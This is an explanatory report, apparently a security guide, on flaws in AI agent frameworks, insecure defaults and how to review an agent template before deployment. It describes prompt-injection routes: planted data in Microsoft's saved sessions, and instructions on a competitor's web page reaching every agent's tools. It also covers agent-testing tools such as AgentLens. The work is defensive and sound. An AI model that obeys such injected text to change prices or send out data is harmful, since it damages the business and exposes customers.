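| LangChain and LangGraph | Unsafe loading and database injection | Fixed the SQLite injection within three weeks and the others later | CVEs |
| CrewAI | Weak fallback and missing checks, as in CERT/CC's note | Removed the code tool and added checks | CVEs |
| CrewAI | Vulnerable PDF parser | Not established | Not established |
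| Microsoft Agent Framework | Unsafe loading of saved sessions | Hardened the framework and paid $10,000 | No CVE |
| Google ADK | Development assistant reachable without a login | Disputed the finding, then made a partial fix and paid $3,133.70 | No CVE |
| Cloudflare | Code from one customer could reach another's secrets | Rated two findings critical, fixed them and paid | No CVE or advisory |

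In Microsoft's case, one user could use prompt injection to plant harmful data in a saved session, and the data ran as code on the server when another user rewound the session. Tal says Microsoft redesigned how the framework saves objects, but doesn't make clear what replaced the old method. According to morphic's account of The Register's report, Microsoft issued no CVE because the framework was not yet generally available. The limited availability reduces how many people were at risk, but anyone still running an early version won't find an advisory about the flaw.

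The Google flaw is most similar to the unsafe defaults in PraisonAI and Langflow. ADK included an assistant that helped developers build agents and could write files. According to Callahan, the assistant accepted network requests without a login by default, and ADK left it out of the list of available applications. An attacker could use it to run code and reach API keys and Google Cloud accounts.

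Callahan reports that ADK's command for deploying an agent to Google's cloud also published the development assistant, so a developer using that command could have put the assistant online without knowing it was there. Callahan doesn't say what the partial fix left open. Morphic found no Google advisory confirming the dispute or the later changes, so the account of Google's refusal rests on The Register's reporting.

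### How many flaws come from defaults

A default caused a flaw if a safer setting would have prevented it without any repair to the code. A default made a flaw worse if the code was faulty anyway, but the setting exposed more people or increased the damage. By this test, about half of 31 published cases have no clear connection with a default:

| Role of defaults | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the flaw | PraisonAI's missing login; Langflow's automatic login; Agnai's fixed password; the AWS toolkit's broad role; CrewAI's fallback when Docker stops; AutoGen's fallback to the host; Google ADK's development assistant; LangGraph's cache | 8 |
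| Made it worse | LangChain's serialization; LangGraph's MessagePack loading; Langflow's public flows; Langflow's leftover account; Paperclip's authenticated mode; CrewAI's restricted interpreter; the network leak in AWS's code interpreter | 7 |
| No clear role | LangGraph's SQLite, Redis and JSON flaws; Microsoft Agent Framework's saved sessions; two flaws in Semantic Kernel; CrewAI's address checks, path checks and PDF parser; AutoGen Studio's connection point; Paperclip's local mode; two package-name flaws in AWS's kit; two permission flaws in Dialogflow CX; Cloudflare's customer separation | 16 |

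Some of these placements are debatable. CERT/CC attributes CrewAI's missing address and path checks to its default configuration, which would move two cases from the last group to the first. The LangGraph cache is a mild example of a harmful default, because developers had to turn on caching first.

The cases aren't a random sample either. Research into logins, permissions and sandboxes tends to find bad defaults, but many weak defaults never get an advisory. Porat and Tal's findings are a somewhat fairer test, because the two researchers looked for flaws in the frameworks' code, whatever the cause. Of their 12 findings in the table, defaults caused two and made three worse, and the other seven had no clear connection to a default.

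A developer could have removed the eight flaws in the first group by changing a setting, if they knew about it. The other 23 needed code fixes. But defaults matter more than these counts suggest, because they also affect how much harm an attacker can do through an ordinary bug. For example, code that an attacker runs through LangGraph's saved state has the same access as the agent program.

### Updating every part

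Updating a framework's main package may leave the faulty code in place. LangGraph's fixes are spread over four packages, each with its own version number. Pip, Python's usual installer, normally doesn't update a supporting package if the installed version still meets the main package's requirements. A developer who updates `langgraph` may therefore still have an old `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite`. For the cache flaw, SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-27794* tells PostgreSQL users to update `langgraph-checkpoint-postgres` to 3.0.3, as well as updating `langgraph-checkpoint`.

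Whether a given version is fixed can also depend on the language. Averlon's *CVE-2025-68665* describes LangChain's serialization flaw in the JavaScript library and reports a severity score of 8.6. Version 0.3.80 of the core package fixes the flaw in JavaScript, but the Python package with the same version number still has it.

Public records may disagree about which update to install. For the MessagePack flaw, GitHub lists `langgraph` 1.0.10 as the fixed version, while Porat's timeline lists `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), no patch is publicly known. For the JSON flaw, OSV lists versions of several LangGraph packages, including its command-line tool, although the fix is in `langgraph-checkpoint` alone, so a scanner that relies on that list could raise a false alarm. When records conflict, the safest course is to update both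 `langgraph` and `langgraph-checkpoint` and check whether the fix also needs a setting.

Some faulty code comes from outside the framework. CrewAI used a separate library to extract text from PDF files. Tal says the vulnerable parser dated from about 2005, and suspects that CrewAI's developers didn't realise that extracting text would also make it process images and fonts. The library is an indirect dependency, meaning that the project needs it only because another package uses it. The shop's developer may never have heard of it, because the template names only CrewAI and the installer adds the rest. The developer therefore has to check everything installed on the server, not just the packages listed in the template.

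Templates can preserve old flaws by pinning packages, which means naming an exact version to install. Anyone who copies a template that pins `langchain-core` to 1.0.0 will install the serialization flaw, even years after the fix. LangChain's reporting rules exclude templates, so the warning will appear only in the package's own advisories.

Pinning still gives everyone on a project the same code and keeps out untested releases, including any that an attacker has tampered with. Updates can also break working programs, as LangChain warned when it tightened its serialization defaults. GitHub's advisory says that saved objects from trusted partner packages will load without changes, but elsewhere it describes the new default as limited to types in `langchain-core`. A developer who relies on these objects should load some old records in a test copy before updating the live server.

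A reasonable compromise is to keep the pins and use a tool that proposes an update when an advisory appears. Such tools depend on vendors publishing advisories. Cloudflare told Tal that its policy for the project was not to issue CVEs or advisories, even though it also distributes the affected software for self-hosting. Tal points out that someone who had pinned the January version would find no mention of the flaws in the release notes for the June version that fixed them. Developers need to update software like this on a regular schedule, even without a warning.

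## Whether developers change the settings they are given

A template that pins an old package, omits a login or assigns a role with broad permissions causes trouble only if developers copy it and leave those settings unchanged. Critics of weak defaults assume that developers mostly keep what they copy, so safer templates would lead to safer systems. This is plausible, but reading a framework's code can't confirm it because it is a claim about how developers behave.

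### From a template to a break-in

Suppose a project publishes a template for a shop agent, and the template's server has no login. The template leads to a break-in only if four things happen:

1. A developer copies it.
2. The server still has no login when it goes live.
3. Strangers can reach the server.
4. One of them does damage.

Adding a login to the template changes only step 2, and some developers will turn the login off again. The number of break-ins that the change prevents is

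*N* × (*k* − *o*) × *e* × *h*

- *N* is the number of developers who copy the template.
- *k* is the share who would go live without a login under the old template.
- *o* is the share who would do so under the new one.
- *e* is the share of servers without a login that strangers can reach.
- *h* is the share of those that someone damages.

Suppose 1,000 developers copy the template, *k* is 70%, *e* is 20% and *h* is 50%. The old template leads to 70 break-ins. If 10% of developers turn off the new login, the new template leads to 10 break-ins. If 60% turn it off, it leads to 60, only 10 fewer than the old one. The formula assumes that *e* is the same under both templates, but it may be higher under the new one, because someone who removes a login on purpose may be setting up a public demo.

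### Copied code and copied settings

Good evidence that developers copy insecure code comes from websites written in PHP. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) turned insecure code from a handful of popular tutorials into search patterns that ignored details such as variable names. They searched 64,415 GitHub projects for these patterns and checked the matches by hand. They found 117 flaws that closely resembled the tutorials' code, and confirmed that eight came from a single tutorial.

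The eight confirmed cases show that insecure examples end up in other people's software. Some of the other 109 may be independent mistakes, since two programmers can write the same bad database query. The study can't show how often developers copy tutorial code, because nobody knows how many of the projects' developers had read those tutorials.

People also publish copies of insecure settings. In *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, Morag (2026), who works for the security company Flare, searched Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made container images, for a command that makes the database MongoDB accept connections from any address. The search found 763 images, but they came from only 30 namespaces (roughly, publishers), so they represent far fewer than 763 separate decisions. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. Downloads don't show how many databases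 were open, because someone also has to make the container's port reachable.

Settings can spread by accident. The security company Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and found that 428 included a developer's local Claude Code settings file. The permissions in such a file probably do nothing unless someone opens the package's folder as a project. The files posed a more immediate danger to the publishers, because 33 of them contained credentials.

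### MongoDB before and after its default changed

MongoDB is a useful test because its maintainers changed the default and outsiders could count the open servers. By default, older versions accepted connections from any address and didn't require a login. A user reported the problem in February 2012. According to *It's the Data, Stupid!* from Shodan, a search engine for devices and servers on the internet, version 2.4.14, from April 2015, was apparently the last to accept connections from any address by default. In July 2015, Shodan found nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers without access controls.

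The number of exposed MongoDB databases did not fall as people moved to newer versions, which suggests that the old default was not the whole problem. In December 2015, Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported at least 35,000 of them. The most common version was 3.0.7, which by default listened only on localhost.

Shodan suggested that owners were either deliberately opening the newer versions to the internet or upgrading while keeping their old configuration files. Its counts can't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for templates. If owners kept their old files, the original setting outlasted the fix and a safer default years earlier would have helped them, but it would have made little difference if they opened the new versions deliberately.

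The counts are also rough. *SoK* (2016), a review of how the design of internet protocols leads to insecure deployments, reports more than 40,000 unprotected MongoDB databases in February 2015. The three counts from that year therefore fall by about 10,000 and then rise by about 5,000, which may reflect differences in method. Shodan also reported in July that 40% of the open servers, or about 12,000, ran version 1.8.1. That version was missing from December's list of the five most common, where the top version ran on only 3,010 servers. Shodan didn't report how many MongoDB servers were properly protected, so the share left open could have fallen while the number rose.

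Over the longer period from December 2015 to January 2026, the number of fully open MongoDB servers fell by about 91%. Using Shodan's data, Morag found 3,100 in January 2026, out of more than 200,000 visible servers. A safer default could produce such a slow decline as owners retire old servers and configuration files, but attackers also gave owners a strong reason to secure their servers. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) reported about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, half of them held to ransom. The default probably contributed to the decline, but these figures can't show how much.

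### Defaults and warnings across many products

Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022), in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, compared 25 popular open-source programs that people manage through a web page or programming interface, such as build servers and code notebooks. Nine let strangers take control in their default state. Another five were secure by default but easy to misconfigure, and four had changed an insecure default:

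| Program | Earlier weakness | Version that changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins | Anyone could run commands | 2.0 (2016) |
| Jupyter Notebook | No password | 4.3 (2016) |
| Joomla | A stranger could take over an unfinished installation | 3.7.4 (2017) |
| Adminer | Accepted an empty database password | 4.6.3 (2018) |

Karl and colleagues scanned nearly all public IPv4 addresses and found 4,221 servers running these programs without the protection they needed. More than half were still unprotected four weeks later. Programs with secure defaults were much less prone to compromise.

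That supports the case for safer defaults, although the programs also differ in what they do and who runs them. A company that chooses a program with a secure default may be more careful about everything else. Comparing old and new versions of one program would avoid much of this problem, and the scan recorded version numbers for that purpose.

Many maintainers warn users and leave the default as it is, but Karl and colleagues found a warning in only three of the nine programs that were insecure by default. Even clear instructions may not be enough. *SoK* describes the security instructions for Redis, another database, as "clear and simple", yet cites a scan that found more than 175,000 unprotected Redis, MongoDB and Memcache servers. That total isn't broken down by product, so Redis servers may still have been better protected than the others.

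The Register (2015) quoted a researcher at the security company BinaryEdge complaining that organisations kept exposing these databases despite explicit warnings from the developers. The misconfigured servers belonged to small businesses and to some of the largest companies. This is evidence that even experienced teams sometimes leave unsafe defaults in place, although large companies run more servers, so their rate of mistakes could be low.

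### What carries over to agents

The database research applies most directly to agent servers such as PraisonAI and Langflow, because they have the same weak setting and attackers find them in the same way, but the harm may differ. Of the 3,100 open databases that Morag counted, 1,416 (45.6%) had already lost their data and contained a ransom note. Any attacker can delete the data in an open database, whereas the damage on an agent server such as PraisonAI's depends on what the agent can do.

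The research applies less well to broad roles and missing sandboxes. A scan can't detect them, and an attacker must first hijack the agent to exploit them, for example through prompt injection. A developer could keep a weak sandbox setting for years without harm, so Morag's 45.6% would be a poor estimate of the risk. Developers may also be more likely to leave the setting unchanged, since nothing goes wrong to draw their attention to it.

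### What 157 agent projects contain

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the safeguards and tests in 157 open-source agent projects. Each project had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub in May 2026, could be run, and let a model act, such as by calling a tool or editing a file. About 46% were coding assistants or other software engineering agents. Reviewers recorded where each agent could act, what limited its actions, how the developers tested it, and how untrusted text or an agent's mistake could lead to a sensitive action.

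Ordinary software tests appeared in 137 projects (87.3%). Ninety-five (60.5%) had tests related to security or safety, but only eight (5.1%) tested the agent against prompt injection or similar attacks.

Dai and colleagues also checked whether each project had the safeguard most relevant to the sensitive things its agent could do:

| What the agent can do | Projects | Relevant safeguard | Projects that have it |
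|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | 148 | Sandbox or other isolation | 103 (69.6%) |
| Reach files | 153 | Sandbox or other isolation | 107 (69.9%) |
| Reach credentials | 155 | Protected storage, or removal from logs and output | 99 (63.9%) |
| Gain tools from plugins | 144 | An explicit list or configuration of plugins | 105 (72.9%) |
| Use a browser | 119 | Limits on sites, pages or session data | 87 (73.1%) |

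For each ability, between a quarter and just over a third of the projects lacked the relevant safeguard. Of the 148 projects that could run commands, 137 had "approval and authorization controls", but that category includes API logins, so the figure doesn't show how many projects require a person's approval before running a command.

A project may also have a safeguard in one place but lack it in others where it matters. In 152 of the 157 projects, the agent could do similar things by several routes. The shop's agent might ask for approval when a customer requests a refund in the chat window, but issue the same refund without asking when another program calls it directly. A reviewer who found the approval code would count the safeguard as present. Dai and colleagues describe one project in which a request without a login could reach the host's command line. They treat such cases as possible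 problems for developers to review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

These figures show that developers of popular agents do add protection, which counts against the idea that nearly everyone leaves an agent unchanged. But the study doesn't show whether the projects began from templates. Like Hu's study of 70 projects, it doesn't establish whether a safeguard is on by default. Its reviewers recorded what they saw in the code and documentation without testing whether it worked, and they didn't calculate how often they agreed with one another.

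### Developers who loosen a strict default

Developers also turn off strict settings. Claude Code originally required approval for many actions, but users could save rules in a file to allow similar actions in future. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub repositories.

| What the rules allowed without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Running the file search program `find`, which can also start other programs | 29.0% |
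| Deleting files with `rm` | 22.2% |
| Contacting any web address with `curl` | 21.3% |
| Sending code changes to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Running any Python script | 14.5% |

These developers did change their settings, mostly to give the agent more freedom. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. Claude Code often prompted the changes by offering to save a rule after repeated approvals, and the suggested rule could be broad. Someone who had approved one Python script several times might end up allowing every Python script.

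UpGuard's sample of published settings files can't show what share of all users loosened their settings. People who never saved a rule may have no such file, so the sample largely leaves out those who kept the default. The file is also meant to stay on the developer's own computer, and people who publish it may be less careful than others. Some of them may have put prohibitions in a different settings file.

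A product can limit the damage when people loosen its settings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of 11 coding agents, describes how OpenCode limits its "always allow" answers. Someone who always allows a `git commit` command also allows later `git commit` commands, but not every `git` command. A maintainer can therefore reduce *o*, the share of unsafe systems under a strict default, by offering people narrower exceptions to that default.

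Some developers tighten one setting and leave another alone. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, examined 104 public OpenClaw configuration files, 49 of them templates, and could read 82. Of those 82, 62.2% set a login for the gateway, 3.7% limited what the agent could execute, and none turned on the sandbox. OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default in spring 2026, so even the people who set a login kept that default.

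Public configuration files are weak evidence about systems that serve real customers. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that a configuration file shows only that someone set up an agent in the repository at least once. The developer may have abandoned it soon afterward, and a company may apply stricter settings when it deploys the same code. Internet scans are better evidence because they find running servers, but some of those servers are experiments or decoys.

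### Settings that don't do what developers expect

A developer may also be unaware of a setting, or try to change it and fail. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, collected 5,669 bug reports about five agent frameworks, covering January 2023 to March 2026. They compared causes in a sample of 250 reports from each of AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain and LangGraph. Misconfiguration was the most common cause, at 18.9%. Another 4.6% came from documentation that didn't match the software. In 3.7%, the framework accepted an input or a configuration change but didn't respond as expected and gave no explicit error.

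Most of the bugs in Zhu and colleagues' misconfiguration category have little to do with security. The category includes missing credentials, wrong model settings and incompatible packages, and they left out theoretical security reports in which nobody had observed a failure. Bug reports also miss many unsafe settings, since these seldom stop a program from working. The study still suggests that developers often misunderstand a framework's configuration. Only 5.5% of the sampled bugs showed up as a crash, so a developer may not notice a mistake quickly.

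*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes a default in CrewAI's planning feature. When a developer turned on planning, CrewAI called OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, even if the agents used another company's model, and the documentation didn't mention that this required an OpenAI key. The person who reported the problem noticed it because the call failed. A developer whose machine had an OpenAI key would have seen no error, and might have sent planning requests to OpenAI without knowing.

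### A comparison that would settle the matter

Langflow's recent change to requiring a login by default offers a better test than MongoDB's. Researchers could use the scanning method of Karl and colleagues:

1. Each week, find the Langflow servers that are reachable from the internet, and record each one's version and whether it requires a login.
2. Separate new installations from upgrades, since an old settings file can keep automatic login on.
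3. Compare the share of new installations without a login before and after the change.
4. Make the same comparison for a similar tool whose default stayed the same.

The estimated effect is Langflow's change minus the other tool's change. Suppose the share of servers without a login falls from 40% to 10% for Langflow and from 35% to 30% for the other tool. Langflow's share fell by 30 percentage points, but 5 of those may reflect a general trend, so the estimated effect of the new default is 25 points. With about 350 new Langflow servers before the change and 350 after it, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in Langflow's own figures. Allowing for the other tool's trend would require more servers.

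Upgraded servers are worth studying separately from new installations. If most upgraded servers still allow access without a login and new installations don't, upgrading is leaving the old settings in place, as Shodan suspected with MongoDB. If new installations also allow it, owners are turning the login off.

A scan would still miss servers inside company networks, and it can't detect sandboxes or approval steps. For permissions, comparing the two versions of OpenCode's permission system might partly answer the question, because the original allows most actions inside a project by default and the second denies them. But if users can choose between the versions, more cautious users will probably choose the stricter one, which would bias the comparison.

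A randomised trial would avoid this problem. With developers' consent, a framework's setup command could randomly give each new project either the current configuration or a stricter one. After 90 days, researchers would record which settings were in force, whether the project served real customers, and whether the developer had given up on the framework. They should keep every project in its original group, even if its developer had turned off the stricter settings, because that is part of the effect of a strict default. They should also compare experienced and new developers, since the strict default may affect only the new ones. Break-ins would probably be too rare to compare between the groups, so the trial would measure whether safer settings stay in place. Researchers would need other evidence to estimate how much harm those settings prevent.

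## Reviewing a template before it is deployed

A developer who adopts a template can check the settings themselves before the agent goes live, and most of the checks need no special tools.

### A template with five risky tools

Suppose the shop finds a template for tracking competitors' prices, in which a supervisor agent directs three worker agents. A web reader looks up competitors' products. A database worker compares them with the shop's sales and updates the shop's prices. A code runner opens price lists that the web reader downloaded and draws charts. All four agents share one conversation history, and all their tools use one company account.

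Five of the tools can change the shop's data or send it to an outsider:

| Tool | Agent | What it can change or send |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | Web reader | Anything the model puts in the web address |
| `run_query` | Database worker | Any record in the database |
| `set_price` | Database worker | Any price |
| `run_python` | Code runner | Anything the company account can reach, to anywhere on the internet |
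| `send_email` | Supervisor | Anything in the shared history, to any address |

`fetch_page` can reveal a customer's details, because requesting a page sends its address to the site's owner, and the address can contain those details. A reviewer could easily leave this tool out because it seems only to read.

An injected instruction on a competitor's page enters the shared history, where every agent reads it. Text from the web can therefore influence all five tools.

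### The review in order

| Step | Evidence to ask for | Sign of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List tools and credentials | The tool list from the running program, and each account's permissions as the service reports them | Someone copied the list from the README |
| 2. Mark where untrusted text enters | Every source the agents read, and who can write to it | The list contains only the chat window |
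| 3. Trace what each agent can see and do | The messages each agent received in a test run, and the agents it can start | The diagram shows separate agents, but they share a history |
| 4. Check what happens when a safeguard fails | Logs from runs with each safeguard switched off in turn | The job finished and left a warning in the log |
| 5. Check network access | Connection attempts from another computer and from inside the sandbox | Someone tested only on the machine that runs the server |
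| 6. Check versions | The packages installed on the server, their advisories and any setting a fix needs | The scanner finds no known flaws, but the fix is off by default |
| 7. Test and record | What changed in the database or the mail log after each test | The model refused, so nobody tested the tool's own limit |

The review starts with tools and credentials because they determine the most damage a hijacked agent can do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls this problem "excessive agency". It moved the problem from sixth place to third in its 2026 list of risks for language model applications, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems*. The ranking reflects expert opinion, so it only modestly supports reviewing tools and credentials first.

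In step 1, the reviewer should print the tool list from the running program. For LangChain's Deep Agents quickstart, the list would include the built-in tools that don't appear in the sample code. For the shop's template, it would also show that every tool uses the same account.

Step 2 finds more sources than the web pages. The downloaded price lists come from strangers, and the database contains customers' comments.

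For step 3, the reviewer can put a harmless, unusual phrase on a test page and search every agent's messages for it. In the template, the phrase appears in all four conversations. Not finding the phrase is weaker evidence than finding it, because a worker may have paraphrased the page.

In step 4, the reviewer stops Docker, disconnects any reviewing model and leaves an approval request unanswered. A safeguard passes if the risky action doesn't happen.

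Step 5 tests traffic in both directions. The reviewer tries to open the agent's editor from another computer without logging in. A test script inside the sandbox tries to contact a server the reviewer controls, both directly and through a DNS lookup. The lookup needs its own test because AWS's code interpreter once left that route open.

For step 6, the reviewer needs to check the packages installed on the server, since they may differ from those in the template. The same check should cover settings, such as LangGraph's strict mode.

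Step 7 needs two kinds of test. The reviewer should ask the agent to sell a laptop for one cent, and should also call `set_price` directly with that price to check that its code rejects it. If the model refuses the request, the first test doesn't show whether `set_price` would have rejected the price.

Tests that run the model need many repeats. If an injected instruction works once in 20 attempts on average, there is about a 60% chance that all of the first ten attempts will look safe. The reviewer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

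The review record should include the date, package versions, settings, results and the name of the person who accepted any remaining risk. The tests should be easy to run again, because a later change to the prompt or model can make a template fail tests it previously passed. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is meant to turn known attacks into tests that run after every such change, but the project is at an early stage and OWASP describes many of its features as plans.

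### Making four changes and counting again

The shop now changes the template, and the reviewer counts how many tools an agent influenced by text from the web could still use to change data or send it to an outsider.

| Change | Tools that leave the count | Tools left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 |
| Separate the credentials | `run_query`, because its new account can only read the sales tables; `send_email`, because its new account can write only to staff | 3 |
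| Pass only structured results between agents | `fetch_page`, because the reader no longer receives the shop's data | 2 |
| Isolate the code runner | `run_python`, because it now has no network access and no credentials | 1 |
| Require approval for `set_price` | None, but a person must allow each change | 1 |

As in the earlier pricing example, code accepts only a product number and a price from the reader. The reader now receives only product numbers and competitors' addresses. The code runner still opens files written by strangers, so it also needs a sandbox. Until the shop isolates the code runner, a script could also find the new accounts' passwords on the server and undo much of the first change.

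The last tool still counts because a false price on a competitor's page would fit the price field. The approval request should therefore show the old price, the new price and the page the new price came from.

### What the changes cost

Suppose the agent proposes 40 price changes a week. People using the best approval screen in the invoice study took 33 seconds per item, and at that rate someone would spend 22 minutes a week reviewing the changes. Waiting for approval may cost the shop more than the reviewer's time. If a competitor cuts a price on Friday evening and nobody reviews the agent's proposed change until Monday, the shop's price stays too high all weekend.

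The agents also lose some abilities. The reader can no longer explain that a low price is for a refurbished model, so the shop might match the wrong product. Adding a field that accepts only "new", "used" or "refurbished" would solve that, but the developer has to anticipate each such field. The agent can no longer email a report to a supplier, and if a script needs a missing library, someone has to install it in the sandbox first.

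### What the count leaves out

The count gives every tool equal weight, although misuse of `set_price` could cost the shop far more than a leaked chart would. It also doesn't measure how often the model would follow an injected instruction, and it is correct only if the new controls work. A flaw in the sandbox would put `run_python` back on the list.

Text from other sources needs a separate count. If the sales tables contain customers' comments, a comment can still reach the database worker, which has access to `set_price`. The approval step covers that route too, but the comment could also end up in an email to staff, perhaps with a malicious link. The count also leaves out harm that doesn't involve any of the five tools. For example, a manager might read a false price in the report and change the shop's price by hand.

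For these reasons, the count is better for comparing two versions of one template than for comparing different products.

### Which guidance a reviewer can check

Reviewers can also follow published guidance, such as OWASP's or a detailed design pattern from Open Security Architecture, a site that publishes free security patterns. The pattern, *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* by Aurelius and Vitruvius, was updated in March 2026 and sets out 33 controls in areas such as isolation, tools and communication between agents.

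OWASP's cheat sheet for agents, as the commentator akulakov summarises it, agrees with the Open Security Architecture pattern on the main points. Both recommend least privilege, approval for dangerous operations and distrust of outside text, as does much of the advice from governments. According to *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026), security agencies from five countries published guidance in May 2026 that calls for least privilege, human oversight and starting with low-risk tasks.

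The individual recommendations vary in how easily a reviewer can check them:

| Recommendation | Source | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust user input, retrieved documents and replies from other services | OWASP | Look for each source in the list from step 2 |
| Run agents in containers with read-only system files and no administrator rights | Open Security Architecture | Try to change a system file |
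| Allow connections only to listed addresses | Open Security Architecture | Try an address that isn't listed |
| Make access tokens expire after the session | Open Security Architecture | Try an old token |
| Give each agent only the inputs meant for it, not the full history | Open Security Architecture | Search for the test phrase from step 3 |
| Never let the agent that proposes an action approve it | Open Security Architecture | Compare the two identities, though both agents may use the same model |
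| Screen every message for prompt injection | Open Security Architecture | Confirm that a filter exists; the pattern sets no pass mark |
| Test over multiple runs | Open Security Architecture | Choose a number of runs first |
| Validate input strictly and provide human oversight | OWASP, as reported by TechRepublic | Decide first which inputs and which actions |

The last row comes from TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, a short news summary, so OWASP's own documents may be more precise. On 10 November 2026, OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for people who build and defend agents. A reviewer should use it instead of the 2025 edition.

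Open Security Architecture has an easily checked rule that a worker must never have more permissions than the agent that started it. This rule would have stopped the triage agent in Google's repository from starting an agent with more permissions. It is awkward to apply to the shop, though, because the supervisor can't change prices but its database worker can, so even the improved template breaks the rule. Giving the supervisor the price account would fix this, but it would also make a hijacked supervisor more dangerous. It is probably better to limit what the supervisor can ask the worker to do and to keep the approval step.

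Reviewers should also be careful with the pattern's references to OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, because anyone who matched the two documents by number would mark the wrong risks as covered. Aurelius and Vitruvius cite an eleventh entry, which doesn't exist. They also call the tenth entry "Cross-Agent Trust Exploitation", but in the copy of the published list from Auth0, a company that sells login software, the tenth entry is "Rogue Agents" and insecure communication between agents is seventh.

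The pattern is more useful on who should make each decision. Aurelius and Vitruvius say the business owner should choose what an agent may do without approval, and warn that developers left to guess will choose "maximum autonomy" because it is easier to build. They give no data for this, but the advice suits the shop, where a manager knows better than the developer how large a price change needs review.

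### Practising on insecure samples

Reviewers can practise on OWASP's *Insecure Agent Samples*, a collection of deliberately unsafe code and settings for six frameworks, including LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The samples show how mistakes in using a framework create risks that are on OWASP's list for language model applications.

OWASP also collected unsafe agents at a hackathon in New York on 1 April 2025. The participants ranged from students to senior architects and built their agents in about two hours. Two security companies' scanners then examined the results. OWASP (2025) describes three of the agents in its account of the event:

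| Agent | Fault |
|---|---|
| Several LangGraph agents that search the web for clinical trials and match them to patients in a database | A user could ask them to edit a patient's record |
| An agent that summarises text | A user who guessed another person's ID could add false text to that person's stored history |
| A LangGraph agent that writes and runs database queries | It ran the model's query without checking it |

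OWASP concluded that it is "incredibly easy to write an insecure agent". The organisers had invited people to build insecure agents, so the event is poor evidence of how often developers build them by accident.

The first agent closely resembles the shop's template because both combine web text and private records in one system. OWASP attributes the agent's fault to an unvalidated, unsanitised prompt. But a read-only database account would block every edit, whereas a filter would have to recognise every way of asking for one. A reviewer can compare the two fixes by working through the sample.

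A team can also use the samples to test its review process, by giving one to a colleague who hasn't seen the answers, or to a scanner, and counting the faults found. A reviewer that misses a shared password in a sample may well miss one in the shop's template. A good score is weaker evidence, particularly for a reviewing model, because its training data may have included the samples and their explanations. Anyone who runs a sample should do so in a sandbox without real credentials.

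### What a code scanner finds

Automated tools can do part of the review. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a free scanner that reads an agent's Python code and configuration files without running the agent. Within each function, the scanner checks whether untrusted input, such as a tool's arguments, reaches a dangerous operation. It also searches for stored passwords and checks MCP configuration files for problems such as broad file access or a missing login. It scanned 22,009 lines of code in 0.87 seconds, so a developer can run it after every change.

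Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit and two general-purpose scanners on 22 samples with 42 known faults:

| Scanner | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 of 42 (95%) | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 of 42 (24%) | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 of 37 (30%) | 0 |

The paper doesn't explain why Bandit's results add up to only 37 faults. About 87% of Agent Audit's reports were correct. All six false alarms came from its rules for MCP configuration, which flagged safe settings. Agent Audit missed a password in a Markdown document. It also missed a fault involving a background process because the team hadn't implemented the rule to detect it.

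The same team built the scanner and the test set, so the 95% may not hold for other software. A later comparison by another team suggests it doesn't.

### What a tool that runs the agent finds

That comparison comes from Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, a November paper about a tool that tries to trigger each suspected fault:

1. AgentLens reads the code and configuration, and maps the agent's parts and the connections between them.
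2. It marks suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards on the map.
3. It looks for paths from places where untrusted text enters to sensitive operations, such as running a command.
4. A language model writes a test for each path, as part of an ordinary-looking task of up to five turns.
5. AgentLens runs the agent and checks whether a security violation happened. Security experts then review the findings.

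AgentLens found 70 paths and confirmed 44 faults in five popular coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the faults have CVE numbers. Nobody knows how many faults the five agents contain, so these results don't give a detection rate.

In a separate test, Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on 20 published flaws in one version of OpenClaw, and it found 15 (75%) with no false alarms. With only 20 flaws, the true detection rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Without AgentLens, the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two of the flaws in each of three attempts, so memorization of published flaws probably doesn't explain most of the result.

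Lv and colleagues also compared three tools on two agents, counting only the faults that people could confirm:

| Tool | Langflow | Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz, which tests with single prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit's reports on Langflow included harmless dummy keys in test files. It scored zero here but 95% in its own test, partly because its own test required it to point to the right line of code, while this one required it to find a real fault in a working agent. Lv and colleagues also ran the rival tools themselves, and someone who knew those tools better might have got better results.

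AgentLens can trigger faults that an outsider couldn't exploit alone. In one Aider case, a malicious README file pointed to an internal address, but the attack also needed a user to ask Aider to fetch that address, which the test simulated.

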